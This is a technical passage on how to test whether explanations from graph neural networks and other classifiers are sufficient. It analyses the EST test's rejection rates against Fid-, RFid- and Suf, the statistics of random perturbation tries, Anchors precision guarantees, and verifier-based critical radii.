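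To compare EST with other tests, Azzolin and colleagues apply the worst-case rule to all of them. For a collection D of graphs with their explanations,

rejection rate = (1/|D|) Σ max over tried G′ of 1[f(G′) ≠ f(G)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the label changes and 0 if it stays the same. The slack for very unsure predictions applies here too, and it matters for the counting model. Half of all tries delete the violet node. When such a try leaves more blue nodes than red ones, the extractor cannot signal "positive", so the classifier outputs 0.5. This counts as a change, as it should, because the original answer has disappeared.

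### Rejection rates at fifty tries

Azzolin and colleagues gave each test fifty tries per explanation, except tests such as Fid- that have only one perturbed input to try. The table gives rejection rates in per cent for SMGNN, GSAT and DIR, in that order, averaged over repeated training runs. The ideal rate is 100 in the first four rows and 0 in the last two, where Azzolin and colleagues designed the explanations to be adequate.

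| Explanations | Fid- | RFid- | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, counting | 12 / 12 / 32 | 0 / 11 / 8 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 48 / 49 / 48 |
| False, images | 88 / 65 / 93 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| False, molecules | 59 / 21 / 70 | 72 / 70 / 75 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 96 / 94 / 97 |
| False, sentiment | 8 / 51 / 50 | 4 / 14 / 5 | 14 / 7 / 12 | 54 / 62 / 49 |
| Adequate, counting | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 76 / 78 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
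| Adequate, images | 1 / 1 / 22 | 1 / 15 / 1 | 75 / 35 / 86 | 1 / 5 / 7 |

The figures for false explanations are the same in the third version of the paper, dated 28 February 2026, and in the conference slides by Azzolin and colleagues.

EST is the only test that rejects about half or more of the false explanations in every combination. Every other test rejects 12 per cent or less in at least one combination. EST is also fairly stable between training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 5 points except for GSAT on sentiment, where it is 15 points, compared with 31 for Fid-.

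On the counting task, though, EST still passes half of the explanations, all of which are worthless, probably because its tries often don't include a perturbation that leaves more blue nodes than red, which would lead to a rejection. In a graph with 12 red nodes and 8 blue ones, about 13 per cent of tries do this, so fifty tries will almost certainly include one. With 40 red and 20 blue nodes, only 0.3 per cent do, and the chance of a rejection in fifty tries is 14 per cent. With 60 red and 20 blue, the chance is below one in 700,000 per try. EST therefore rejects the false explanation when the counts are close and passes it when they are lopsided. Azzolin and colleagues found that its rejection rate rises with more tries, as these probabilities would predict.

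Suf's near-perfect rates on the images and molecules are due in large part to the worst-case rule. On the molecules, replacing the complement shifted the predicted probabilities by only 31 to 39 points on average, depending on the architecture. Yet 99 per cent of the explanations failed, because at least one of the fifty tries nearly always changed the label.

Azzolin and colleagues also included tests of necessity, which fail for a different reason. Fid+ removes the explanation and checks whether the prediction changes. Removing a degenerate explanation does change the prediction, because the classifier loses its signal, so the explanation passes as necessary. On the molecules, Fid+ rejected only 4 to 5 per cent of the false explanations. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity doesn't solve the problem, because the green node passes both Fid- and Fid+ in a negative graph.

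### Adequate explanations

To check that the tests were not simply too strict, Azzolin and colleagues used the same training method to plant explanations they considered sufficient. In the counting task, these are all the red nodes in a negative graph or all the blue nodes in a positive one. In the images, they are the digit's pixels and their immediate neighbours.

EST rejected 1 to 7 per cent of these explanations and Suf rejected 35 to 93 per cent.

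The counting half of this check is less fair to Suf than it looks. Take a positive graph with 12 blue nodes and 8 red ones, where the explanation is the 12 blue nodes. Deleting red nodes can never make the graph negative, so the explanation passes every perturbation EST can make. Suf might instead replace the red nodes with the complement from another positive graph, one that has 40 blue nodes and 30 red ones. The result has 12 blue nodes and 30 red ones, and the label flips. The flip is informative, because the model compares the two colours and the explanation leaves out the number of red nodes. These explanations are adequate under deletion, which is EST's own perturbation family, but inadequate under replacement. On this task, EST's low rate of false rejections follows largely from how Azzolin and colleagues chose the explanations.

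This problem is smaller in the image half, because the complement there is mostly background. For the molecules and sentences no such check exists, because nobody can list everything that bears on the label. The benchmark therefore shows that EST rejects 94 to 97 per cent of the false explanations for molecules, but not how often it rejects good ones.

In a further experiment, Azzolin and colleagues made the false explanations harder to recognise. They coloured two corner pixels of each digit image to indicate its label, as a stand-in for a protected attribute, and trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its surroundings, which is what a person would expect to see. Both models still relied heavily on the corner colours. When the researchers swapped these for the colours of other digits, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 3.4 per cent for GSAT and 0.1 per cent for SMGNN.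 The models also used the digit, since blacking it out reduced both models' accuracy to chance.

EST rejected 54 per cent of GSAT's explanations and 51 per cent of SMGNN's. Fid- rejected about as many, 45 and 51 per cent, while RFid- rejected 16 per cent of GSAT's and none of SMGNN's. The colour swap changes nearly every prediction, so nearly all these explanations are insufficient under replacement. EST probably misses so many of them because it can delete a coloured pixel but can't recolour it.

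### What Theorem 3 proves, and what the sampler does

Azzolin and colleagues back up EST with a theorem about three kinds of explanation:

- A prime implicant explanation keeps the label the same in every extension, and no smaller part of it does so.
- A minimal explanation receives the original label when the model runs on it alone, and no smaller subgraph of the input does.
- A non-label-preserving explanation receives a different label when the model runs on it alone.

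In the counting model, the green node is a minimal explanation for a negative graph, because a graph without red or blue nodes is a tie, and the model labels ties negative. For the same reason, the violet node doesn't preserve the label of a positive graph. Theorem 3 states that EST passes prime implicant explanations and rejects the other two kinds.

The theorem's statement is slightly broader than its proof. The proof shows that any minimal explanation that passes EST is also a prime implicant, so the theorem is best read as saying that EST rejects minimal explanations that are not prime implicants. Some explanations are both. For the classifier that looks only for an edge, one edge is a minimal explanation, and it rightly passes EST because every extension contains it. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues show that the two notions coincide in tasks where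 the label depends on the presence of a particular pattern. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether a prime implicant explanation can itself be degenerate.

A bigger difficulty is that the theorem assumes the tester evaluates every extension. To show that EST rejects an explanation that does not preserve the label, the proof uses the fact that the explanation alone is one of the extensions. In practice, the sampler almost never draws it. In a positive graph with 20 red and blue nodes, the complement of the violet node has 21 nodes, and each try has about a 1 in 2 million chance of deleting them all. A test with fifty tries therefore has about a 1 in 42,000 chance of including the explanation alone, and in larger graphs the chance is practically zero.

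Every graph that Fid- or RFid- produces is also an extension, so an exhaustive EST would reject every explanation that either of them rejects. Fid- rejected 22 per cent of DIR's adequate image explanations, while the sampled EST rejected only 7 per cent. For GSAT's, RFid- rejected 15 per cent, though this figure varied widely between runs, and the sampled EST rejected only 5 per cent. An exhaustive EST would therefore wrongly reject at least 22 per cent of DIR's adequate explanations and at least 15 per cent of GSAT's. The study doesn't show that any one version of EST has both the guarantee, which requires the exhaustive version, and the low false rejection rates, which were measured with fifty samples.

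A tester can close part of this gap by always including the explanation alone as a fifty-first try. This would reject every explanation that does not preserve the label, including the violet node. It would also raise the false rejection rate for DIR's image explanations to at least 22 per cent, the rate under Fid-.

### Normally trained models

Azzolin and colleagues then tested whether degenerate explanations also appear when nobody plants them. They trained the same architectures with their usual losses, but generally chose settings that favour small explanations. For DIR, they reduced the share of nodes it keeps from 50 to 1 per cent in the counting task and from 60 to 10 per cent in the sentiment task. Its accuracy fell by only about two points in each case, which suggests that DIR can encode a signal for the label in a few nodes, even though Theorem 1 doesn't cover it.

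The table gives EST's rejection rate in per cent and shows what the explanations contained, based on the examples Azzolin and colleagues inspected. They left out DIR on images and molecules because its accuracy there was too low.

| Task | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 59: one red or one blue node | 70: the violet node, or one blue node | 87: the green and violet nodes, for negative graphs |
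| Images | 2: the digit and some background | – | 99.5: background pixels |
| Molecules | 65: mostly single common atoms | – | 75: mostly single common atoms |
| Sentiment | 0: the whole sentence | 50: punctuation and common function words | 4: emotional words |

Several of these models produced nearly the same explanations that Azzolin and colleagues had planted elsewhere, and the older tests often failed to reject them. One run of DIR on the counting task highlighted violet for negative graphs and about one blue node for positive ones. EST rejected 47 per cent of that run's explanations, RFid- rejected 22 per cent and Fid- rejected none.

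GSAT's explanations for the counting task are a milder failure. The single red node they highlight is at least relevant to a negative label, but they don't show that the model has to count all the red and blue nodes. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues inspected, EST rejected 59 per cent of these explanations, Fid- rejected about 1 per cent and RFid- rejected none.

These results are weaker evidence about the tests than the planted ones, since nobody knows for certain what a normally trained model relies on. Azzolin and colleagues mostly compare EST's verdicts with their own impression of a few explanations. The images allow an independent check because the digit's location is known. For these, the researchers measured how well the relevance scores separate the digit from the background, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GSAT scored 82.5 and SMGNN 43.2, which agrees with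 EST's rejection rates of 2 and 99.5 per cent respectively.

GSAT's rejection rate on sentiment was zero because it gave almost every word a relevance score close to 1, so its explanations covered the whole sentence and left the tester nothing to delete. EST cannot detect irrelevant features in an otherwise adequate explanation, a limitation that Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge. If an explanation passes in every extension, so does any larger explanation that contains it, because every extension of the larger one is also an extension of the smaller one. Adding the green node to a set of 12 red ones therefore can't cause a rejection, although a reader would again conclude that green nodes matter. A prime implicant can't contain such padding, because by definition no smaller part of it would be enough, but EST does not test that requirement. Reporting explanation size beside the rejection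 rate would at least reveal cases as extreme as GSAT's.

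## How rejection rates grow with the number of perturbations tried

Azzolin and colleagues checked whether EST would reject more of the worthless explanations in the counting task if it tried more perturbations per explanation. Using one architecture, GSAT, with its planted green and violet nodes, they raised the number of perturbations, b, to as many as 1,000. EST's rejection rate rose from about 49 per cent at fifty perturbations to about 65 per cent. The rates for the single-input tests, Fid- and Fid+, stayed constant, and those for the remaining tests either did not improve or levelled off near 17 per cent.

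Azzolin and colleagues present this as an easy improvement, though raising the number of tries per graph from 50 to 1,000 requires twenty times as many runs of the model. For the 500 graphs in the test set, the total rises from 25,000 runs to 500,000. The rejection rate increases by 16 percentage points, and a third of the worthless explanations still pass.

### The chance of at least one flip

Let p be the probability that one random perturbation changes the prediction. It depends on the explanation, on the model and on how the tester draws perturbations. If the tries are independent, all b of them leave the prediction unchanged with probability (1 − p)ᵇ. The worst-case rule rejects in every other case:

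chance of rejection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ

Each explanation i in a collection of n has its own pᵢ, and the expected rejection rate is the average of these chances:

rejection rate(b) = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵇ]

After b tries, one more try raises this rate by the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵇ, which shrinks as b grows, so the curve is steepest at the start. The early tries reject the explanations with a large p, which leaves those with a small p for later tries. The ceiling is the share of explanations with p above zero, since an explanation whose p is zero is never rejected.

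The measured curve also implies that p varies a lot between graphs. If all explanations had the same p, a rejection rate of 49 per cent at 50 tries would mean a p of about 1.3 per cent, and 1,000 tries would reject practically every explanation. The actual rate at 1,000 tries was only 65 per cent, so many explanations must have a far smaller p.

A flat curve is harder to interpret, because p may be either zero or very small for the remaining explanations. If a model counts nodes exactly, p is zero for RFid- in every graph. But RFid- rejected 11 per cent of GSAT's explanations at fifty tries, so the trained network responds to edges in some graphs.

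Azzolin and colleagues point out that EST draws its subgraphs at random, so duplicates become more likely as b grows, and they suggest smarter sampling as future work. Duplicates matter in small graphs. A complement of five nodes has 32 possible node deletions, and fifty random tries cover only about 25 of them on average, so a tester would do better to run all 32. In a graph with 100 coloured nodes, 1,000 tries will almost never repeat a subgraph. Avoiding duplicates would not help there, because the difficulty is that p is small.

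### Lopsided graphs

The value of p and the figures that follow are calculated, not measured, for an idealised model that counts the coloured nodes without error. In a positive graph with B blue and R red nodes, where B is larger than R and the explanation is the violet node, each coloured node survives a try with probability one half. The label flips if the surviving blue nodes do not outnumber the surviving red ones.

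1. Let X be the number of surviving blue nodes and Y the number of surviving red ones. The label flips if X ≤ Y.
2. Adding the number of deleted red nodes, R − Y, to both sides gives X + (R − Y) ≤ R.
3. The left side counts surviving blue nodes plus deleted red nodes. Each of the B + R coloured nodes adds one to this count with probability one half, like a coin toss.
4. So p is the probability of getting at most R heads in B + R tosses, or p = P(Bin(B + R, ½) ≤ R).

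With 60 blue and 40 red nodes, p is the chance of getting at most 40 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is 2.8 per cent. The table gives the results for five graphs with 100 coloured nodes each.

| Blue / red | p | Chance of rejection, 50 tries | Chance of rejection, 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 45 | 0.18 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 15 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.028 | 76% | over 99.9% | 104 |
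| 65 / 35 | 0.0018 | 8% | 83% | about 1,700 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.00004 | 0.2% | 4% | about 76,000 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.0000003 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | about 11 million |

The violet node is equally worthless in all five graphs. Raising b from 50 to 1,000 makes a large difference for the 65/35 graph, some difference for the 60/40 graph and almost none for the other three.

A short derivation shows how the detectable margin depends on b. Let m = B − R be the margin and N = B + R the number of coloured nodes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the result of many coin tosses strays from its average, gives

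p ≤ exp(−m² / 2N)

The chance of at least one flip in b tries is at most b × p. For a rejection to be at least as likely as a pass, b × p must therefore be at least one half, which requires

m ≤ √(2N ln 2b)

For graphs of a given size, the margin EST can detect therefore grows no faster than roughly the square root of the logarithm of b. By exact calculation, with 100 coloured nodes, the largest margin with at least an even chance of rejection is 22 for 50 tries, 32 for 1,000 and 48 for a million.

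This model also predicts the whole curve. If the count of each colour is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 50, which respects the dataset's limit of 100 coloured nodes per graph, the formula gives a rejection rate of about 49 per cent at fifty tries and about 65 per cent at 1,000. These are almost exactly the rates Azzolin and colleagues measured, though the match depends on the assumed counts, so some of it may be luck. The model would also explain why EST's rates for the three architectures were so similar at fifty tries (48, 49 and 48 per cent), because the architecture should hardly matter if the colour counts and the sampling procedure determine the rate.

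Under the same assumption, EST's rejection rate can rise to at most about 98 per cent, because p is zero only for negative graphs with no blue nodes, where no deletion can make blue the majority. At 1,000 tries the rate is still far below that limit, and reaching 90 per cent would take millions of tries.

The ideal model labels a lone violet node negative, so Fid- should reject the explanation of every positive graph, or about half of the dataset. Fid- actually rejected 12 per cent of GSAT's explanations, with large differences between training runs, so the trained network evidently behaves differently from the ideal model on nearly empty graphs. EST seldom produces such graphs, which may be why the ideal model predicts EST's rejection rate so well.

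### Fifty tries without a flip

A pass after b tries does not show that p is zero, but it does make a large p unlikely. If p were so large that fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would end without a flip, the tester can rule it out with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is where

(1 − p)ᵇ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/b

By the rule of three, if 50 tries produce no flip, we can be 95 per cent confident that p, the chance of a flip on each try, is below about 6 per cent. After 1,000 tries without a flip, that limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million tries without a flip.

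The 95 per cent confidence applies to one explanation at a time. If an auditor tests 500 explanations that each have a p of 6 per cent, about 23 will pass fifty tries by luck. The auditor needs a limit of roughly 9/b instead of 3/b to have the same confidence that it holds for all 500 at once. For 1,000 tries, that limit is 0.9 per cent.

Even a tight limit on p reveals little about what the explanation leaves out. For the violet node in the 70/30 graph, p is about 0.00004, well below any limit that 1,000 tries can establish, yet the explanation omits every feature the model uses. The rule of three limits how often perturbations drawn in one particular way change the label. Drawing them differently can give a much larger p for the same explanation.

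### Fixing the precision instead of the number of tries

Some methods allow a small p by design. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule that lists a few features of the input. In the paper's example, a classifier labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive, and the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are present. The method replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. The precision of a rule A, written prec(A), is the share of these perturbed inputs that keep the label, or 1 − p in the notation above. Precision is the same kind of average as RDT-Fidelity, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that it equals their measure of local sufficiency if both use the same distribution of inputs.

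Ribeiro and colleagues require precision to reach a target τ, which they set at 0.95. Because nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, they settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted risk of error. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing earlier rules, keeps the same guarantee. Among the rules that meet this guarantee, Anchors is meant to choose the one that applies to the most inputs. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that, in practice, the default implementation looks for the shortest rule, since short rules tend to apply to more inputs. For text, by default it also replaces words with a placeholder instead of random words, so its reported precision is for texts full of placeholders.

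The number of tries is an outcome of the procedure:

1. The search starts with an empty rule and forms candidates by adding one feature at a time.
2. It estimates each candidate's precision from samples, together with a lower and an upper confidence bound.
3. It keeps sampling the candidate with the best average and the rival with the highest upper bound, until the leader's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound, give or take a small tolerance.
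4. It then samples the winner until the lower bound is above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound is below τ. In the second case the search adds another feature and continues.

In Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*, δ defaults to 0.05, and the search starts with 100 samples and uses batches of 100.

The number of samples step 4 needs depends on how close the true precision is to the target and on the type of confidence bound. A rule that never fails needs 59 samples to establish a precision of 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A rule with a true precision of 0.96 needs about 2,700. Both figures leave out the correction for comparing several candidates. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of the method, compared candidates using bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 600 samples even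 for the rule that never fails. The 2018 version uses a bound that becomes much narrower when flips are rare.

Fifty tries without a flip establish a precision of at least about 0.94, so a pass under the worst-case rule is nearly as strong as an Anchors guarantee. However, Anchors tolerates some flips, while the worst-case rule rejects an explanation after one. Given enough samples, Anchors will accept an explanation with a precision of 0.97, but the worst-case rule has a 78 per cent chance of rejecting it at fifty tries and will almost certainly reject it at 1,000.

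A target of 0.95 is too lenient for the counting task. When perturbations are drawn as EST draws them, the violet node has a precision of 0.972 in the 60/40 graph and 0.99996 in the 70/30 graph, so it qualifies as an anchor in both. Under the earlier assumption about colour counts, a precision test with this target would reject a little under 40 per cent of these worthless explanations, even with unlimited samples. EST rejects more than that with fifty perturbations. A precision guarantee helps someone who wants to know how often the label will hold on similar inputs, but an auditor looking for a hidden feature needs to find the rare label flips that the guarantee allows.

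### Searching for a flip

Random sampling is a slow way to find these rare flips. For the 70/30 graph, a tester needs about 76,000 random tries for a 95 per cent chance of a rejection. A tester who suspects that the model counts blue nodes can delete 40 of them, which leaves 30 of each colour and flips the label on the first try. This graph is one of the extensions in EST's definition, but EST's random procedure would almost never produce it. A tester who doesn't know which colour matters can delete all the nodes of one colour at a time. This takes at most three tries, because the complement of the violet node contains only three colours.

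A tester can also use the model's output to guide the search, but only if the reported probability of "positive" falls gradually as the blue majority shrinks. The tester deletes one node at a time in random order, keeps the deletion if the probability falls, and restores the node if it doesn't. Every blue deletion stays and every red one is undone, so the tester reaches 40 blue deletions after about 57 tries on average. This doesn't work on the ideal version of the planted model, which gives "positive" a probability of 1 until the blue majority disappears, so the tester can't see which earlier deletions helped.

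In supplementary experiments, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* compares how well several methods, including random and guided search, find the highest-scoring explanation of a text within 1,000 runs of the classifier. This goal differs from finding a flip, but both require finding a rare subset of words among a very large number. Random search draws subsets independently. The guided method, parallel local search, runs ten searches side by side. Each moves to a new subset by swapping kept words for hidden ones, and stays there only if the score improves. The searches share a record of the subsets already tried, so they never evaluate one twice.

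On sentences short enough to check every subset, guided search and random search both nearly matched exhaustive search. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with texts of around 300 words, guided search outperformed random search after 1,000 runs and was still improving, while random search had levelled off. Random search is therefore good enough when the complement is small, but its disadvantage grows with the size of the input.

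*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used exact reasoning about the model to check the output of Anchors for models made of decision trees. It classed an explanation as "optimistic" if some input with the same feature values received a different prediction. The share of optimistic explanations was 3.0 per cent on a loan dataset, 80.5 and 84.4 per cent on two others, and over 99 per cent on the remaining two. An explanation with high estimated precision can therefore still have a matching input that receives a different prediction.

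Whether this counts against Anchors is disputed. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) relies on Ribeiro and colleagues' definition of an anchor, under which changes to the other features "do not matter", so a single counterexample refutes the explanation. But Ribeiro and colleagues also write that the prediction is "(almost) always" the same, and a target of 0.95 allows exceptions. The exact check also covers every combination of feature values, including some that the sampling procedure would hardly ever draw. The figures of 3.0 to 99.7 per cent are best read as the share of explanations with at least one exception. They do not measure how common the exceptions are.

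The rule of three assumes independent random tries, so it does not apply to guided search, which chooses each try based on earlier results. An explanation still fails if a guided search finds a flip, but if the search finds none, the tester cannot put a limit on p. An auditor who wants both a limit on p and a good chance of finding rare flips can divide the tries between random sampling and guided search.

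### The missing curve for adequate explanations

Azzolin and colleagues measured the effect of more tries only on false explanations. For adequate explanations, they report a single rejection rate for each combination of model and task, so their results don't show how many additional adequate explanations EST would reject at 1,000 tries.

The formula for the rejection rate limits what the rate at 1,000 tries can be, given the rate at fifty. Suppose a test rejects a share s of adequate explanations at fifty tries. If those explanations have a large p and all the others have a p of zero, the share at 1,000 tries is still s. If all the explanations have the same small p, the share rises to 1 − (1 − s)²⁰, because 1,000 tries are twenty rounds of fifty, and no other mixture gives a higher share. If the reported rates are for fifty tries, the possible rates at 1,000 are as follows.

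| Adequate explanations | Reported EST rate | Possible rate at 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT, counting | 1% | 1 to 18% |
| GSAT, images | 5% | 5 to 64% |
| DIR, images | 7% | 7 to 77% |

For GSAT on the counting task, the gap between the rejection rates for false and adequate explanations is 48 points at fifty tries. At 1,000 tries the gap could be from 47 to 64 points, so the rise in the rejection rate for false explanations from 49 to 65 per cent does not by itself prove that a larger b separates good explanations from bad ones better. It probably does on this task, because adequate explanations survive every deletion in the ideal model, so their p is zero and extra tries do not raise their rejection rate.

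For images, however, EST already rejected 100 per cent of the false explanations at fifty tries, so further tries can only add false rejections. They would eventually add some for DIR, since an exhaustive EST would reject at least 22 per cent of DIR's adequate explanations. The best number of tries therefore depends on the task, and a tester can find it only by plotting the rates of correct and false rejection against b.

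Recording how many tries flip the label, not just whether any do, would show how much further the rejection rate would rise with more tries. If most of DIR's rejected image explanations flipped on twenty of their fifty tries, the rate is probably near its final value. If they flipped on just one, many other explanations judged adequate probably have a similar flip probability p and passed by luck, and 1,000 tries would reject a large share of them.

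## How verdicts change as larger perturbations are allowed

Allowing larger perturbations adds new inputs to the set being tested, whereas extra tries search the same set more thoroughly. The effect of size is easiest to follow for numerical features, such as pixel brightness or blood pressure, because the tester can raise the size smoothly from zero. Researchers have also built tools for such features that cover every allowed change instead of a sample.

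### Sufficiency within a distance

The tester keeps the explanation S at its original values and lets the complement move anywhere within a distance ε of the original input. The explanation is sufficient within ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S and satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The inputs within ε of x are called a "ball", whatever shape they form. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change in any single feature, so an ε of 0.1 lets every feature of the complement change by up to 0.1 at once. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) use the term robust sufficiency when the label has to stay the same under every allowed change. They distinguish it from baseline sufficiency, where the label has to stay the same when the complement is set to one fixed set of values, and from probabilistic sufficiency, where it has to stay the same with a probability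 of at least 1 − δ. The deletion score belongs with baseline sufficiency, and Anchors with probabilistic sufficiency.

Each explanation has a critical radius ρ(S), which is the distance to the nearest input that agrees with x on S and has a different label. If no such input exists, the critical radius is infinite. The worst-case rule rejects an explanation at size ε exactly when ρ(S) ≤ ε. In that case the nearest flip lies inside the ball, and otherwise the ball contains no flip at all. For n explanations, therefore,

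rejection rate(ε) = (1/n) × the number of explanations with ρ(Sᵢ) ≤ ε

The earlier proof for the worst-case rule implies that the rejection rate never falls as the radius grows, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. Two collections of explanations with the same rejection rate at one radius can have very different rates at others.

### A linear classifier

Critical radii are easy to calculate for a classifier that adds up weighted features. Suppose the classifier computes

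score = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 2.5

and outputs "yes" if the score is above 0. For an input of all ones, the score is 3. The most damaging change lowers every complement feature by the full ε, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the complement's weights. (With negative weights, the tester would raise those features and add up the absolute values.) The label flips when this loss reaches 3, so

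ρ(S) = 3 / Σ |wᵢ|, summed over the features outside S

| Explanation | Sum of the complement's weights | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| feature 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| feature 2, or feature 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| feature 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| features 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The tester rejects none of the four single-feature explanations below a radius of 0.6, one at 0.6, three from 0.67 and all four from 1.2. Only a radius between 0.67 and 1.2 leads it to accept feature 1, which has by far the largest weight, and reject the other three.

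Below a radius of 0.55 (the first row of the table), no change to any feature flips the label, so even an empty explanation passes. A pass at such a radius shows that the prediction is stable, but it is not evidence for the explanation.

The critical radius also depends on which feature values are possible. If every feature must lie between 0 and 1, changing the features other than feature 1 can lower the score by at most 2.5, to 0.5. Feature 1 then passes at every radius, while feature 4 still fails at a radius of 0.6. The critical radius changes with the distance measure too. Under straight-line distance, it equals the score divided by the square root of the summed squared weights, which gives 0.90 for feature 4 and 2.0 for feature 1. A reported ε therefore means little without the distance measure and the scale of the features.

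### Random changes of the same size

Testing with random changes of size up to ε is much milder than testing the worst case at the same ε. At a radius of 1.5, feature 1 fails the worst-case test, because its critical radius is 1.2. Suppose instead that each random try moves each of the other three features by an amount drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. A flip requires a loss of at least 3, and the largest possible loss is 3.75, so all three features have to fall by nearly the maximum together. This happens in 0.5 per cent of tries, so the chance that fifty tries reject feature 1 is only 23 per cent.

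The gap widens quickly as the complement grows, because random increases and decreases cancel out. The worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of features, but the typical random loss grows only with its square root. The next table assumes a linear classifier whose complement features all have the same weight, and a radius twice the critical one. The worst-case rule rejects the explanation in every row.

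| Features in the complement | Chance that one random try flips the label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 50 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 700 | below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

With 700 features, about as many as in a small image, the tester would have to raise ε to about 36 times the critical radius before a random try had even a 10 per cent chance of a flip. Real networks are not linear and their features do not have equal weights, so the exact figures will differ, but random sampling is clearly no substitute for a worst-case search on images. Even at the same ε, rejection rates from random noise and from a worst-case search measure different things.

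### Attacks and verifiers

In the linear example, the tester can find the most damaging change from the weights. For a neural network, the gradient gives a rough guide to it. A standard attack starts from a random point in the ball, takes a small step that lowers the score of the original label, moves any feature that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. To test sufficiency, the attacker changes only the complement. Bassan and colleagues use such an attack to train a network that outputs both a label and an explanation. The loss increases if the attack changes the prediction.

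If an attack finds a perturbation within ε that flips the prediction, the explanation is insufficient at that ε, and the distance to the flip is an upper limit on the critical radius. A failed attack doesn't prove that the explanation is sufficient, because a better attack might have succeeded.

A neural network verifier can prove that no allowed perturbation flips the prediction by computing with ranges instead of single inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* illustrates this with a toy network that assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. The explanation is the second and third features, which stay fixed at 1, while the first feature may take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such ranges forward through the network and finds that the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2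 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so this single calculation proves that the network predicts class 2 for every allowed value of the first feature.

The calculated ranges can be too wide. For example, a network might have one free feature z between −1 and 1 and two identical hidden neurons, each of which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the score is 1 plus twice the first neuron minus twice the second, it always equals 1. A verifier that treats the neurons separately gives each a range of 0 to 1, so it can only bound the score between −1 and 3 and can't rule out a negative score. Splitting the problem by the sign of z helps, because both neurons output 0 when z is negative and z when z is positive, so they cancel out and the score is 1 in either case.

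Modern verifiers automate this in a procedure called branch and bound, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe for networks built from such neurons:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a flip, stop and return the flip.
2. Calculate ranges for the scores. If the original label always wins, this part of the problem is proved.
3. Otherwise pick a hidden neuron, split the problem into the case where it is on and the case where it is off, and go back to step 1 for each.
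4. If time runs out before every part is proved, return "unknown".

Each split can double the number of cases, and no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest networks.

Robustness-based scores are older than most of this work. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues, in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2021), proposed Robustness-S, the size of the smallest change confined to the explanation that alters the prediction. Its companion score confines the change to features outside the explanation, so it is the same as the critical radius. They estimated both scores with attacks, which can overestimate a critical radius but never underestimate it. Thomas Fel and colleagues, in *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), used verified perturbation analysis, which gives guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs over a whole region of perturbed images. They rated a patch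 of pixels by how much keeping it fixed reduced the margin by which another label could outscore the original one.

### What a timeout does to the verdict

With a real verifier, a sufficiency test has three outcomes. Suppose the verifier checks 100 explanations, proves 50 sufficient, finds flips for 30 and runs out of time on 20. The rejection rate is then between 30 and 50 per cent. Counting the timeouts as passes would lose the guarantee that every explanation that passes is sufficient, while counting them as rejections would fail some sufficient explanations. If they are counted as rejections, a rise in the rejection rate at larger radii may be partly due to more timeouts, since a larger ball is usually harder to verify.

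The same problem affects methods that use a verifier to build explanations. They start with the whole input as the explanation and test the features one at a time. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same when a feature is allowed to vary along with those already removed, the method removes that feature too. If the verifier finds a perturbation that changes the label, or runs out of time, the feature stays. The resulting explanation is always sufficient, but it may contain many features that nobody has shown to matter.

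When verification has a time limit, a faster verifier can produce smaller explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* saves time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network with wider output ranges. An explanation that is sufficient for the small network is provably sufficient for the original. If it fails on the small network, the method runs the input that caused the failure through the original. If the label doesn't flip there, the method restores some of the neurons and tries again. With 100 seconds per image on MNIST handwritten digits, explanations averaged 204 pixels with this method and 409 with the standard one. The network and radius were the same, so the 205-pixel difference comes from how much each method could verify within the time limit.

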